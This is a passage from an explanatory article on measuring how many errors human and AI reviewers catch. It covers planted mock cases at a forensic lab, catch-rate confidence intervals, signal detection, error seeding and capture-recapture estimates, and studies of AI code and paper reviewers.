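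The division also has to keep false evidence out of national crime databases. It limits mock fingerprint cases to property and non-violent crimes. Examiners search the prints from these cases in a local database, where the centre has registered five invented people. Analysts check every unknown DNA profile against an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples, which keeps mock profiles out of the national database. Mock cartridge cases are not scanned into the national ballistics network, but staff package them as if police had scanned them, according to Neuman and colleagues.

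From September 2015 to December 2018, the centre submitted 973 cases. Analysts finished 901 of these in that time and recognised 51 as tests, or 5.7 per cent. However, 40 of the 901 were firearms verifications, in which a second examiner repeats a comparison without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. The examiners knew about those, so Hundl and colleagues did not count them as recognised or unrecognised. Without them, analysts recognised 51 of 861, or 5.9 per cent:

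| Section | Submitted | Completed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 396 | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 291 | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 120 | 107 | 1 |
| Fingerprint processing | 44 | 34 | 3 |
| Forensic biology | 36 | 16 | 0 |
| Firearms | 26 | 25 | 3 |
| Digital, audio and video | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 932 | 861 | 51 |

The true number may be higher, because an analyst can recognise a mock case and not report it. To encourage reports, the centre gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a mock case and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. Hundl and colleagues found that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. They don't publish the number of wrong guesses, so it's hard to know how many of the 51 were lucky guesses. At least one probably was, because a firearms examiner said that a gun "smelled familiar" although she had never examined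 it.

Small details gave other cases away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, some bullets looked too clean, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. One fingerprint examiner saw the Quality Division in the record of who had handled the evidence, much as an analyst might see a manager's name in a brief's version history. Another time, an employee who didn't know which cases were mock put several with nearly consecutive numbers in the same rack of blood tubes. The centre now tells the employees who fill the racks which cases are mock, to help keep the analysts from finding out.

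Hundl and colleagues rate all 901 completed cases as satisfactory. This is not a 100 per cent catch rate, because a mock case usually requires an analyst to get a result from evidence, whereas a reviewer of an AI draft has to find a mistake in an existing result. The scoring also allows for uncertainty. In the later firearms data, 225 of the examiners' 558 conclusions were "inconclusive", although the items had a definite answer. Neuman and colleagues had made many of the comparisons deliberately hard and did not count these inconclusive answers as errors.

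One mock drug case exposed a failure of checking. The packaging had a box ticked for fingerprint processing, but the supervisor and the analyst both missed it and went ahead with the drug test, which ruled out the fingerprint work. The centre then added a third check.

The programme is still running, and the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Quality Manual* (2026) retains it as a supplement to the tests that accreditation requires. The section figures for 2025 in the centre's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) add up to 362 submissions against a goal of 348, and about 41 of those were blind verifications. The packet has no count of recognised cases for the year. By 2018 the centre was aiming for mock cases equal to 5 per cent of each section's monthly casework, 50 times the rate in the patient-email example.

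### Where the process breaks

An error that an analyst recognises as planted can't count as a catch. Suppose the analyst who reported 13 of 20 planted errors found 3 of them through the manager's name in the version history. Excluding those 3 lowers the catch rate from 65 per cent to 59 per cent (10 of 17). The manager can make this correction only if analysts say how they recognised the planted errors, so it makes sense that Houston asks for reasons. It would be worse if an analyst mistook a natural error for a planted one and left it for the manager to remove, so staff need to treat every error as real.

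The register can also be wrong. A Houston analyst once reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. A manager who finds an unexpected result should check the planted item before blaming the reviewer.

A planted error that the reviewer misses becomes a real error if nobody withdraws it, and a single wrong figure that reaches a client could do more harm than the test was worth. The analyst might approve the brief and paste the $421 million into a slide before the manager opens the holding queue. Or the manager might leave the company while three planted errors are still in circulation. The system should refuse to release any item with an open entry in the register, whether or not anyone remembers the test. It can't block copies already made elsewhere, such as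 the one in the slide, so the manager also has to ask the analyst where else the figure went.

Planting errors in urgent work is difficult because sometimes only the reviewer can tell that it's urgent. For example, a patient's email about a repeat prescription may mention chest pain in its last line. If the draft reply contains a planted error and the system won't send it, the doctor needs a button that immediately restores the correct text and releases the reply. The planted error then counts as neither a catch nor a miss.

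Hunter and colleagues would let doctors go further and suspend all drills, which is safer for patients but can distort the measurement. Doctors are most likely to suspend drills when they are busiest, which is probably also when they check least, so the remaining results would make their checking look better than it is. The organisation can at least log when doctors suspend drills and how many drafts they handle during those periods, to see how much work the catch rate leaves out.

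## How a catch rate is calculated and how far it can be trusted

If a manager plants *n* errors and the reviewer catches *k* of them, the catch rate is *k*/*n*. The analyst who checks company briefs caught 13 of 20 planted errors, or 65 per cent. Suppose the manager plants 20 more the next month and the analyst catches 14, or 70 per cent. The analyst may have improved or may just have been luckier. The manager has to decide what counts as a catch before asking which it was.

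### What counts as a catch

If the brief says $421 million instead of $412 million, the analyst might send it back because a different paragraph is badly written. They might mark the revenue figure as wrong but say it should be in euros. Or they might write that the filing gives $412 million. A manager who accepts any objection would count all three as catches. One who requires the right location would count two, and one who also requires the right reason would count only the last.

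The strictest rule best measures whether the analyst found the error, but it takes more work because someone has to read each comment. Sometimes the choice of rule makes little difference. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), eight AI models reviewed scientific code with planted defects, and 295 of their 308 rejections of faulty code named the planted defect.

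A reviewer can also describe an error and approve the work anyway. In one example from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, passed 28 faulty code changes but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Haiku missed 28 errors if the test scores verdicts, but only 12 if it scores comments. For a person's review, the manager could ask whether the comment would have kept the error from reaching the client.

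The rule for what counts as a catch can even decide which reviewer looks better. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), two AI models each read 110 faulty programs eight times. When only objections serious enough to block a program counted, the first model flagged 30.0 per cent of the programs and the second flagged 3.6 per cent. When any objection counted, the figures were 34.5 and 59.1 per cent. The second model raised more objections but graded few of them as serious. Dong calls the any-objection comparison exploratory, and some of the extra objections may have had nothing to do with the fault.

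Partial catches are easier to interpret if the manager reports each stage separately. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, followed 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects and recorded whether the participant noticed the defect, corrected it and verified the correction. The analyst might notice 14 wrong figures but correct only 12. A single score that gave half a mark for each error noticed but not corrected would hide this gap, because ten such errors would score the same as five corrected ones.

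The scoring also needs testing. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found that people scoring an AI code reviewer by hand had recorded findings for four runs that produced no output. Kwon replaced the hand scoring with a program that searches each review for terms specific to the planted defect.

### The range around a catch rate

The analyst's 14 catches out of 20 are a sample of what they would do with many such errors. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

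centre = (*k* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84)

For 14 of 20, the interval has a centre of 15.92/23.84, or 0.668, and a half-width of 0.187, so it puts the true catch rate between 48 and 85 per cent. The previous month's 13 of 20 gives an interval of 43 to 82 per cent, so the two results are no evidence that the analyst improved.

A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives an interval of zero width when a reviewer catches everything, which would mean that 12 catches out of 12 prove a reviewer never misses. The lower end of the Wilson interval for a perfect score is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is 76 per cent for 12 of 12. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an AI model audited 12 pairs of formally verified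 programs, one sound and one with a planted defect. The model caught all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions, and the paper gives an interval of 75.8 to 100 per cent for each rate.

These intervals account only for chance. They do not account for the bias that arises if planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones or come in a different mix of types. Reweighting the results by type can partly correct for the difference in mix.

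### How rare planted errors starve the estimate

A low planting rate keeps a test realistic but produces very little data. In Hunter and colleagues' patient-email example, with one planted error per thousand drafts, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day sees 11 planted errors in 220 working days. If the doctor catches 8 of the 11, the interval for the catch rate is 43 to 90 per cent. Narrowing that to about ten points either side of 70 per cent would take about 80 planted errors, or more than seven years of work.

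Comparing the doctors with one another is risky at these numbers. If 40 doctors all have a true catch rate of 70 per cent, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them will catch four or fewer of their 11 planted errors in a year. An employer who retrained the lowest scorer would often be retraining someone just as good as the others.

Pooling the results helps if the employer wants to know about the whole group. Forty doctors would meet 440 planted errors a year. A pooled catch rate of 70 per cent would then have an interval of about 66 to 74 per cent, or somewhat wider if the doctors differ in ability. The employer could instead plant errors more often, but reviewers would come to expect them.

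### Why a catch rate needs clean items

Dong cites *The replication trap* (Chelate and Heuer, 2026), in which AI models reviewed statistical scripts. According to Dong, the models almost always detected the planted flaws, but they also flagged 17 to 50 per cent of the correct scripts. Suppose 10 of 100 scripts are flawed and a model catches all 10. It will also flag between 15 and 45 of the 90 correct scripts. A person who follows up every flag will find a real flaw in 10 of 25 scripts at best, and in 10 of 55 at worst.

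*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI reviewers of chip designs. They rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs, which the paper describes as the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable. The eight models that reviewed the astrophysics code caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects. Their false alarms varied far more, from none to 40 of the 69 sound changes.

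Clean items are plentiful in live work because they are the ordinary work. The analyst wrongly flagged 5 of at most 176 sound briefs, which gives a fairly narrow interval for the false alarm rate, about 1 to 6 per cent. The main burden is checking each flag, because a "clean" item may contain a natural error. In one of Dong's tests, an AI reviewer flagged 12 of 74 clean items. Dong reports that 8 of the 12 flags correctly identified defects in how the items were made, although AI models made all the ratings in the study. Counting all 12 as false alarms gives a rate of 16 per cent, while leaving out the 8 defective items gives 4 of 66, or 6 per cent. Some tests skip this check. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), for example, counts a correct report of an unplanted defect as a false alarm, which lowers the reviewer's score.

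The scoring rule for false alarms should match the rule for catches. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI models notice when an answer relies on a clause that is no longer in force. In one condition, Google's Gemma model objected to 43 per cent of the correct answers but wrongly disputed the clause's validity in only 4 per cent. A test that counts only validity objections as catches but any objection as a false alarm would make Gemma look worse than it is.

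"False positive rate" can also mean the share of a reviewer's flags that are false, as it does in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). This share can rise even when the reviewer raises fewer false flags. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on clean machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

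### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because they are better at telling faulty items from sound ones, or because they flag items at the slightest doubt. Signal detection theory, which is used in psychology, separates the two. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. The decision threshold is how suspicious a reviewer has to be before flagging an item.

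The formula for sensitivity is:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, and smaller shares become negative numbers. Suppose one analyst catches 70 per cent of planted errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound briefs. Then *d*′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.17. A second analyst catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 20 per cent, so *d*′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. The two are almost equally good at recognising errors, and the second analyst's catch rate is 20 points higher because that analyst has a lower threshold for flagging a brief.

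The manager could probably raise the first analyst's catch rate by telling them to flag anything doubtful, but the analyst would also raise more false alarms. Helping both analysts miss fewer errors without raising more false alarms requires something that improves sensitivity, such as more time or better access to the filings.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten AI models as reviewers of correct and incorrect code written by AI agents. The models differed in how readily they rejected code, but all were poor at telling incorrect code from correct code. The lenient reviewers caught only 5 to 23 per cent of the incorrect code, while the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct code. For every model, the catch rate exceeded the false alarm rate by no more than 15 percentage points. Choosing a stricter reviewer would have raised the catch rate without making the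 review much more informative.

A catch rate can fall while review improves. Dong had an AI model check steps of scientific programs, first presenting the whole research problem as the task and then only the relevant step. With the narrower task, the catch rate fell from 87.7 to 72.8 per cent, but the false alarm rate fell further, from 68.7 to 36.0 per cent, so the gap between them nearly doubled.

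The formula for sensitivity, *d*′, assumes that a reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty items as for sound ones. It also requires a yes-or-no verdict on each item, so it suits a reviewer who approves or rejects a brief better than one who lists ten possible faults. A rate of 0 or 100 per cent makes *d*′ infinite, so analysts often add half a catch and half a miss before calculating. Small samples also make *d*′ imprecise. If the first analyst's 70 per cent comes from 14 of 20 planted errors, *d*′ could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7, even if the false alarm rate is known exactly.

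### How many planted errors a comparison needs

A manager may want to know whether a checklist helps analysts catch more errors. Suppose the true catch rate is 60 per cent without the checklist and 80 per cent with it. The manager wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists. A quick formula for the number of planted errors in each group is:

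7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

A slightly more exact calculation gives 82 planted errors in each group, or 164 in total. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more. For example, telling a catch rate of 70 per cent from one of 80 per cent takes about 294 planted errors in each group.

These numbers are right only if every result is independent, but one analyst's results tend to resemble each other because careful analysts catch more errors than hurried ones. The standard adjustment multiplies the required number of planted errors by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted errors per analyst and *ρ* is the correlation between one analyst's results. *ρ* is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different analysts, and 1 if each analyst catches either everything or nothing. With 10 errors per analyst and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier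 is 1.9, so each group needs 156 planted errors instead of 82, which takes about 16 analysts.

The same problem arises when many people review one error. If 82 analysts all check the brief with the altered revenue figure, the manager learns how often analysts catch that error but almost nothing about how often they would catch others. A test therefore needs a variety of errors as well as enough reviewers. The manager can save some effort by having each analyst review some briefs with the checklist and others without it, because differences between analysts then matter less.

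Researchers can also allow for grouping when they analyse results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) groups its results by planted error, with 145 groups. Dong's 110 faulty programs came from only 56 programming problems, so Dong calculated the intervals by resampling whole problems instead of single programs. This gave an interval of 20.0 to 40.7 per cent for the catch rate of 30.0 per cent. Treating the 110 programs as independent would have given about 22 to 39 per cent, which is too narrow.

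### A result that disappeared

Kwon shows what happens when a test has too few distinct errors. Kwon wanted to know whether an AI code-review system finds more planted defects if it takes a second look. The test used eight code files with planted defects, and each version of the system reviewed every file three times, making 24 runs per version. The single-pass version found the defect in 14 runs. A version with a second pass found it in 22:

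| File | Found with one pass | Found with two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gave a *p*-value of 0.017, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. But the test treats the 24 runs as independent, and the table shows that they were not, since repeated runs on one file mostly gave the same result. By the adjustment formula above, the single-pass version's 24 runs carry about as much information as 12 independent ones.

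Kwon then compared the versions file by file. Two passes did better on five files and tied on three. If the versions were equally good, each of the five files would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all five would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The result was therefore no longer significant. In a second comparison, a different two-pass version found the defect in 18 runs and a competing tool found it in 9. Comparing these file by file increased the *p*-value from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon had made four comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. After Kwon corrected for this as well, no *p*-value was below 0.25.

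A second look may still help, since a test on eight files could reliably detect only a very large effect. Kwon estimates that a better test would need 12 to 25 files, depending on how often the second pass helps. Kwon also chose the file-by-file analysis after seeing the data, and so reports both sets of *p*-values. Chance differences between runs were also large. Two versions of the system sent identical prompts in their first pass, yet one found the defect in 15 runs and the other in 20. The second passes added only 3 and 2 finds, respectively.

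Kwon tested AI reviewers, but the arithmetic is the same for people. If three analysts each check the same eight altered briefs, the manager gets 24 results from only eight errors. Planting 24 different errors and giving each analyst eight of them takes longer to prepare, but it gives much better evidence of what the analysts catch for the same reviewing time.

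## Estimating the errors that every reviewer missed

The catch rate on planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors remain in a piece of work. Suppose an AI model has written a billing program, and a manager plants 20 defects in it before a team checks the code. The team finds 15 of the planted defects, or three-quarters, along with 30 natural ones. If it also found three-quarters of the natural defects, the program started with 40 of them, and 10 remain.

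Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this calculation in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). This is error seeding, which programmers also call bebugging. If *S* is the number of seeded defects, *s* the number of those that the team finds, and *n* the number of natural defects it finds, then:

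estimated natural total = *n* × *S* / *s*

For the billing program, that is 30 × 20 / 15, or 40.

The estimate is rough because the catch rate is rough. The Wilson interval for a catch rate of 15 out of 20 is 53 to 89 per cent, which puts the total number of natural defects at 34 to 56. Between 4 and 26 could therefore still be in the program, and this range doesn't account for chance in how many natural defects the team found.

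The calculation also assumes that seeded defects are as hard to find as natural ones. Cameron (2013) states this condition explicitly in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of university course notes. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and other software reliability specialists, who objected that seeded defects are much easier to find. If the team catches 75 per cent of the seeded defects but only half of the natural ones, the 30 natural defects it found come from a total of 60. It has then missed 30, three times as many as the formula suggests.

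### When the team finds every seeded defect

If the team finds all the seeded defects, *s* equals *S* and the formula gives a natural total of *n*, which means that nothing is left to find. This would be true even if the manager had planted only one defect. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II*, a page by a software-testing company, describes how Mills dealt with the problem. The manager first makes a claim, such as "this program has at most *K* natural defects". The team then tests until it has found every seeded defect. If it has found more than *K* natural defects by then, the claim is false. If not, the confidence in the claim is:

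*S* / (*S* + *K* + 1)

Suppose the manager claims that the program has no natural defects and plants four. The team finds all four and nothing else, so the confidence is 4/(4 + 0 + 1), or 80 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent takes 9 seeded defects, and 95 per cent takes 19. A weaker claim needs more seeded defects for the same confidence. If the manager claims at most three natural defects and plants six, the confidence is 6/(6 + 3 + 1), or 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for that claim, the manager would have to plant 76.

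The formula comes from the case where the claim is only just false, so the program has *K* + 1 natural defects, and where every remaining defect, seeded or natural, is equally likely to be found next. The team wrongly accepts the claim only if a natural defect is still hidden when it finds the last seeded one. This happens when the last defect in the order of discovery is natural, which has probability (*K* + 1)/(*S* + *K* + 1). The team therefore discovers that the claim is false with probability *S*/(*S* + *K* + 1).

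So a confidence of 80 per cent means that if the program had one natural defect, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of finding it before the last of the four seeded ones. It doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance that the program is free of defects. With more natural defects, the team would be even less likely to miss them all. If there were ten, the chance of finding all four seeded defects first would be 1 in 1,001.

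The test is hard to use because the team has to find every seeded defect, which may take a very long time or never happen. The formula also relies on the same assumption that seeded and natural defects are equally hard to find. If the four seeded defects are obvious and the natural one is subtle, the team will nearly always find the seeded ones first.

### Capture-recapture

Reviewers can also estimate how many errors they missed without anyone planting errors, using a method from biology. To estimate the number of deer in a forest, biologists trap some, mark them, release them and later trap again. If half of the second catch has marks, the biologists infer that they marked about half of the population the first time.

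In a review, the errors that one reviewer finds take the place of the marked deer. Suppose Anna finds 24 natural errors in the billing program and Ben, working separately, finds 18, including 12 that Anna also found. Ben found half of the errors Anna found, so he presumably finds about half of all errors, and his 18 would be half of a total of about 36. Together they found 30 different errors, so they both missed about six.

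Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors and have *m* in common:

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

A quicker way to estimate the number of errors missed is to multiply the number only Anna found by the number only Ben found, then divide by the number they both found, which gives 12 × 6 / 12 = 6. Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that turns old books into e-books, gives this formula on its page *Confidence in Page Algorithm* for estimating the misprints left after two rounds of proofreading.

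The Lincoln-Petersen formula is unstable when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the reviewers have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this:

estimated total = (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

The correction barely changes the estimate for Anna and Ben, from 36 to 35.5. But if they had found six and five errors with only one in common, Lincoln-Petersen would give a total of 30 and Chapman would give 20.

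Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argue that a range is more informative than a single number. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is:

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)² × (*m* + 2))

For Anna and Ben the variance is about 14.5, so the standard deviation is 3.8 and a 95 per cent interval for the total number of errors runs from about 28 to 43. They found 30 errors, so they could have missed anywhere from 0 to 13.

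### What makes the estimate too high or too low

Capture-recapture assumes that both reviewers search the same fixed set of errors. If a programmer fixes 8 of Anna's 24 errors before Ben starts, Ben can find only 14 errors, 8 of which are on Anna's list. The estimate is then 24 × 14 / 8, or 42, which is too high. The estimate also rises if Anna and Ben describe the same error in different words and someone counts it twice, because the overlap shrinks. False alarms raise it too. If Anna's list contained six false alarms as well as her 24 real errors, the estimate would be 45.

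The reviewers must also work independently. If Ben sees Anna's list or they discuss the code, they will find more of the same errors and the estimate will be too low. If they divide up the work, with Anna checking the calculations and Ben checking security, they will find few of the same errors however thorough they are, and the estimate will be too high.

The assumption most likely to fail is that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy errors, each of which a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. On average, two independent reviewers find 20 errors each, and about 16 of these are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. Lincoln-Petersen then gives an estimated total of about 24. The reviewers have already found about 24 different errors between them, so they seem to have found almost all of them, but they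 have missed about 16.

The reviewers don't have to be equally good. If Ben finds half of the errors and Anna finds two-thirds, the formula still works, because it estimates Ben's catch rate from the errors Anna found and doesn't use hers.

Biologists have developed four models that make different assumptions about these variations. Software researchers use them too:

| Model | Errors differ in difficulty | Reviewers differ in ability |
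|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | No | Yes |
| Mh | Yes | No |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman are both estimates for model Mt. For Mh, researchers often use an estimate called the jackknife, which treats errors that only one reviewer found as a sign that there are more that nobody found. With *k* reviewers, its simplest version is:

estimated total = errors found + (*k* − 1)/*k* × errors that only one reviewer found

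Anna and Ben found 30 errors, 18 of which were on only one list, so the jackknife gives 30 + 9, or 39. With two reviewers, the jackknife can add at most half the number already found. In the program with 20 hard errors, it would give about 27, which is still far below 40.

None of the four models allows for reviewers who share information or specialise. Briand and colleagues mention a 1997 extension of Mt by Ebrahimi that does.

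### How well the estimates work in software inspection

Researchers at Bell Labs, including Eick, Votta and Vander Wiel, first applied capture-recapture to software inspections in the early 1990s, using it to estimate the number of defects in design documents. Nobody knew the true number, so the researchers asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible. The reviewers thought so, but that is weak evidence, because people who have missed a defect have little reason to suspect it exists.

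Later researchers used documents with a known number of errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for 38 planted spelling and grammar errors in a text. Their estimates of the total number of errors were too low. The estimates improved when they separated the errors that many reviewers had found from those that few had found and made an estimate for each group, but the result depended on the cutoff between the groups.

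Briand and colleagues used more realistic material. Software professionals at a NASA centre had reviewed eight requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known defects, which people had made while writing the original documents and which the experimenters had put back in. Six to eight professionals read each one. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two, three or more reviewers from these results and compared each team's estimate with the true total. Small teams produced estimates that were much too low:

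| Reviewers | M0, median error | Mt (Lincoln-Petersen), median error | Mh (jackknife), median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −36% | −45% | −52% |
| 3 | −28% | −34% | −28% |

An error of −45 per cent means that a pair of reviewers would estimate about 16 defects in a document with 29. Lincoln-Petersen also gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs. With four or more reviewers, models that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5 to 16 per cent. Briand and colleagues therefore advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four reviewers unless it has already worked in the same setting, and recommend the jackknife for four or five. They add that another researcher got reasonable results with three.

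Even if estimates from two reviewers are usually about half the true number, doubling them may not make them accurate. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction without success. It brought the median error close to zero across all the documents, but it multiplied the variance of the jackknife estimates by 3.7. On individual documents, estimates that had been far too low often stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

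El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more optimistic about pairs. They simulated reviews of a document with 30 defects under 48 conditions, 1,000 times each. The chance of finding a defect was the reviewer's ability multiplied by the ease of the defect. A reviewer with an ability of 0.8, for example, found an easy defect (0.9) 72 per cent of the time and a hard one (0.1) 8 per cent of the time. Here is how Chapman's formula did in some of the conditions:

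| Abilities of the two reviewers | Hard defects out of 30 | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 10 | −27% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 20 | −53% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | −10% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | −17% |

Differences in how hard the defects were to find made the estimates less accurate than differences in the reviewers' ability did. Even with two strong reviewers, the estimate was only half the true total when most of the defects were hard to find.

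El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's formula anyway, because they judge it by whether it leads to the right decision. Suppose a company wants each review to find at least 57 per cent of the defects, the average in an earlier survey of inspections, and repeats any review that falls short. If a review finds 20 of 30 defects and the formula wrongly estimates a total of 24, the company still correctly decides not to repeat the review. By this test, using the formula was better than never repeating a review in 39 of the 48 conditions.

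However, never repeating a review is a low standard to beat, and El-Emam and Laitenberger concede that the share of right decisions was often below 70 per cent. The share was lowest, at only 2 per cent, in simulations with two strong reviewers and 20 hard defects. These pairs found about 41 per cent of the defects on average, so the company should nearly always have repeated the review. The reviewers agreed on the easy defects, which made the review look thorough.

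Fewer researchers have tested the method on errors that nobody planted. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) used requirements documents that students had written for real projects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), a review of the field, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife but that there was little experience of using the method in practice.

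### One person and one AI reviewer

None of these evaluations included an AI reviewer, so the size of the estimate's error for a team of one person and one AI model is unknown. The formulas still apply in principle. Suppose an AI model replaces Anna in reviewing the billing program and finds the same 24 errors she did. Ben finds the same 18, including 12 that the model also found. The estimate is again 36 errors, six of which neither reviewer found.

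Now suppose the program contains 12 more errors that break the company's billing policy, such as an outdated late fee. Neither Ben nor the model has seen the policy, so they can't find these errors. Their counts are still 24, 18 and 12, and the estimate is still 36, but the true total is 48 and they have missed 18 errors instead of six. Capture-recapture can only estimate errors that at least one reviewer had some chance of finding. Zietsman's medical coding error, which every AI reviewer missed, would never appear in such an estimate.

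A partial blind spot also lowers the estimate. Suppose a program has 40 errors, of which the person finds 20 and the model finds 24. If they worked independently, they would both find about 12 of the same errors. But if both tend to find the obvious ones, they might have 16 in common. The estimated total is then 20 × 24 / 16, or 30. Together they have found 28, so they appear to have missed two errors when they have actually missed 12.

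The way people normally use AI reviewers makes this worse. Ben often reads the model's comments before he looks at the code. He might confirm 22 of the 24 errors it lists and add four of his own. The estimate is then 24 × 26 / 22, or about 28, which is the number they have found together. The estimate suggests that nothing is left, even though the overlap shows only that Ben agrees with the model. To use capture-recapture, he would have to finish his own list before opening the model's.

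A company might try to reach the recommended four reviewers by adding more AI models, which is cheap. Running one model several times won't help much, since repeated runs found no extra errors in Litvak's benchmark. Different models are better, but they may still miss the same errors, which would push the estimate down. AI reviewers also tend to raise many false alarms, which push it up. Someone has to check every comment before counting it, or the two biases may partly cancel and the estimate may look reasonable only by accident.

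Error seeding can detect a shared blind spot if the manager plants errors in it. Suppose the manager plants 24 errors in the program, which has 48 natural ones, and 6 of the planted errors break the billing policy. Together, Ben and the model find 15 of the other 18 planted errors, none of the 6 billing errors, and 30 of the natural errors. Mills's formula gives 30 × 24 / 15, or 48, which is the correct number of natural errors.

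The estimate is correct only because a quarter of the planted errors and a quarter of the natural ones broke the policy. The manager wouldn't normally know the share among natural errors. With three policy errors among 21 planted ones, the estimate would be 42, and with none it would be 36, the same as for capture-recapture. Calculating the policy errors separately doesn't solve this, because Ben and the model found none, natural or planted, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. But since they found 0 of the 6 planted policy errors, the manager knows to give both reviewers the policy and have them read the code again, which is more useful than a better estimate.

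Planted errors can also show whether capture-recapture is likely to work for a particular pair of reviewers. Natural errors can't show this, because nobody can count the ones that both reviewers missed. Suppose the manager plants 40 errors, of which Ben misses 16 and the model misses 10. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss about four. If they both miss nine, they tend to miss the same errors. In that case both find 23 of the planted errors, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the number planted is 24 × 30 / 23, or about 31 instead of 40. If the natural errors are similar to the planted ones, the estimate for them is probably too low as well. Multiplying it by 40/31 would be the same kind of correction that failed on the NASA documents, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

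## What people catch in AI-written messages, code and medical reads

Researchers have run only a handful of experiments on how many known errors people catch when they work with AI, and most had fewer than 50 participants. When reviewers had to find the errors themselves, catch rates ranged from about a fifth, for inexperienced radiologists given wrong advice on mammograms, to about two-thirds, for technology workers using a checklist to judge a web agent's answers. Some researchers planted the errors, while others used natural errors they had already found.

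### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the patient-email drill that Hunter and colleagues had proposed. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington, and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, though no real patient would receive it. Four drafts contained a serious error:

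- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

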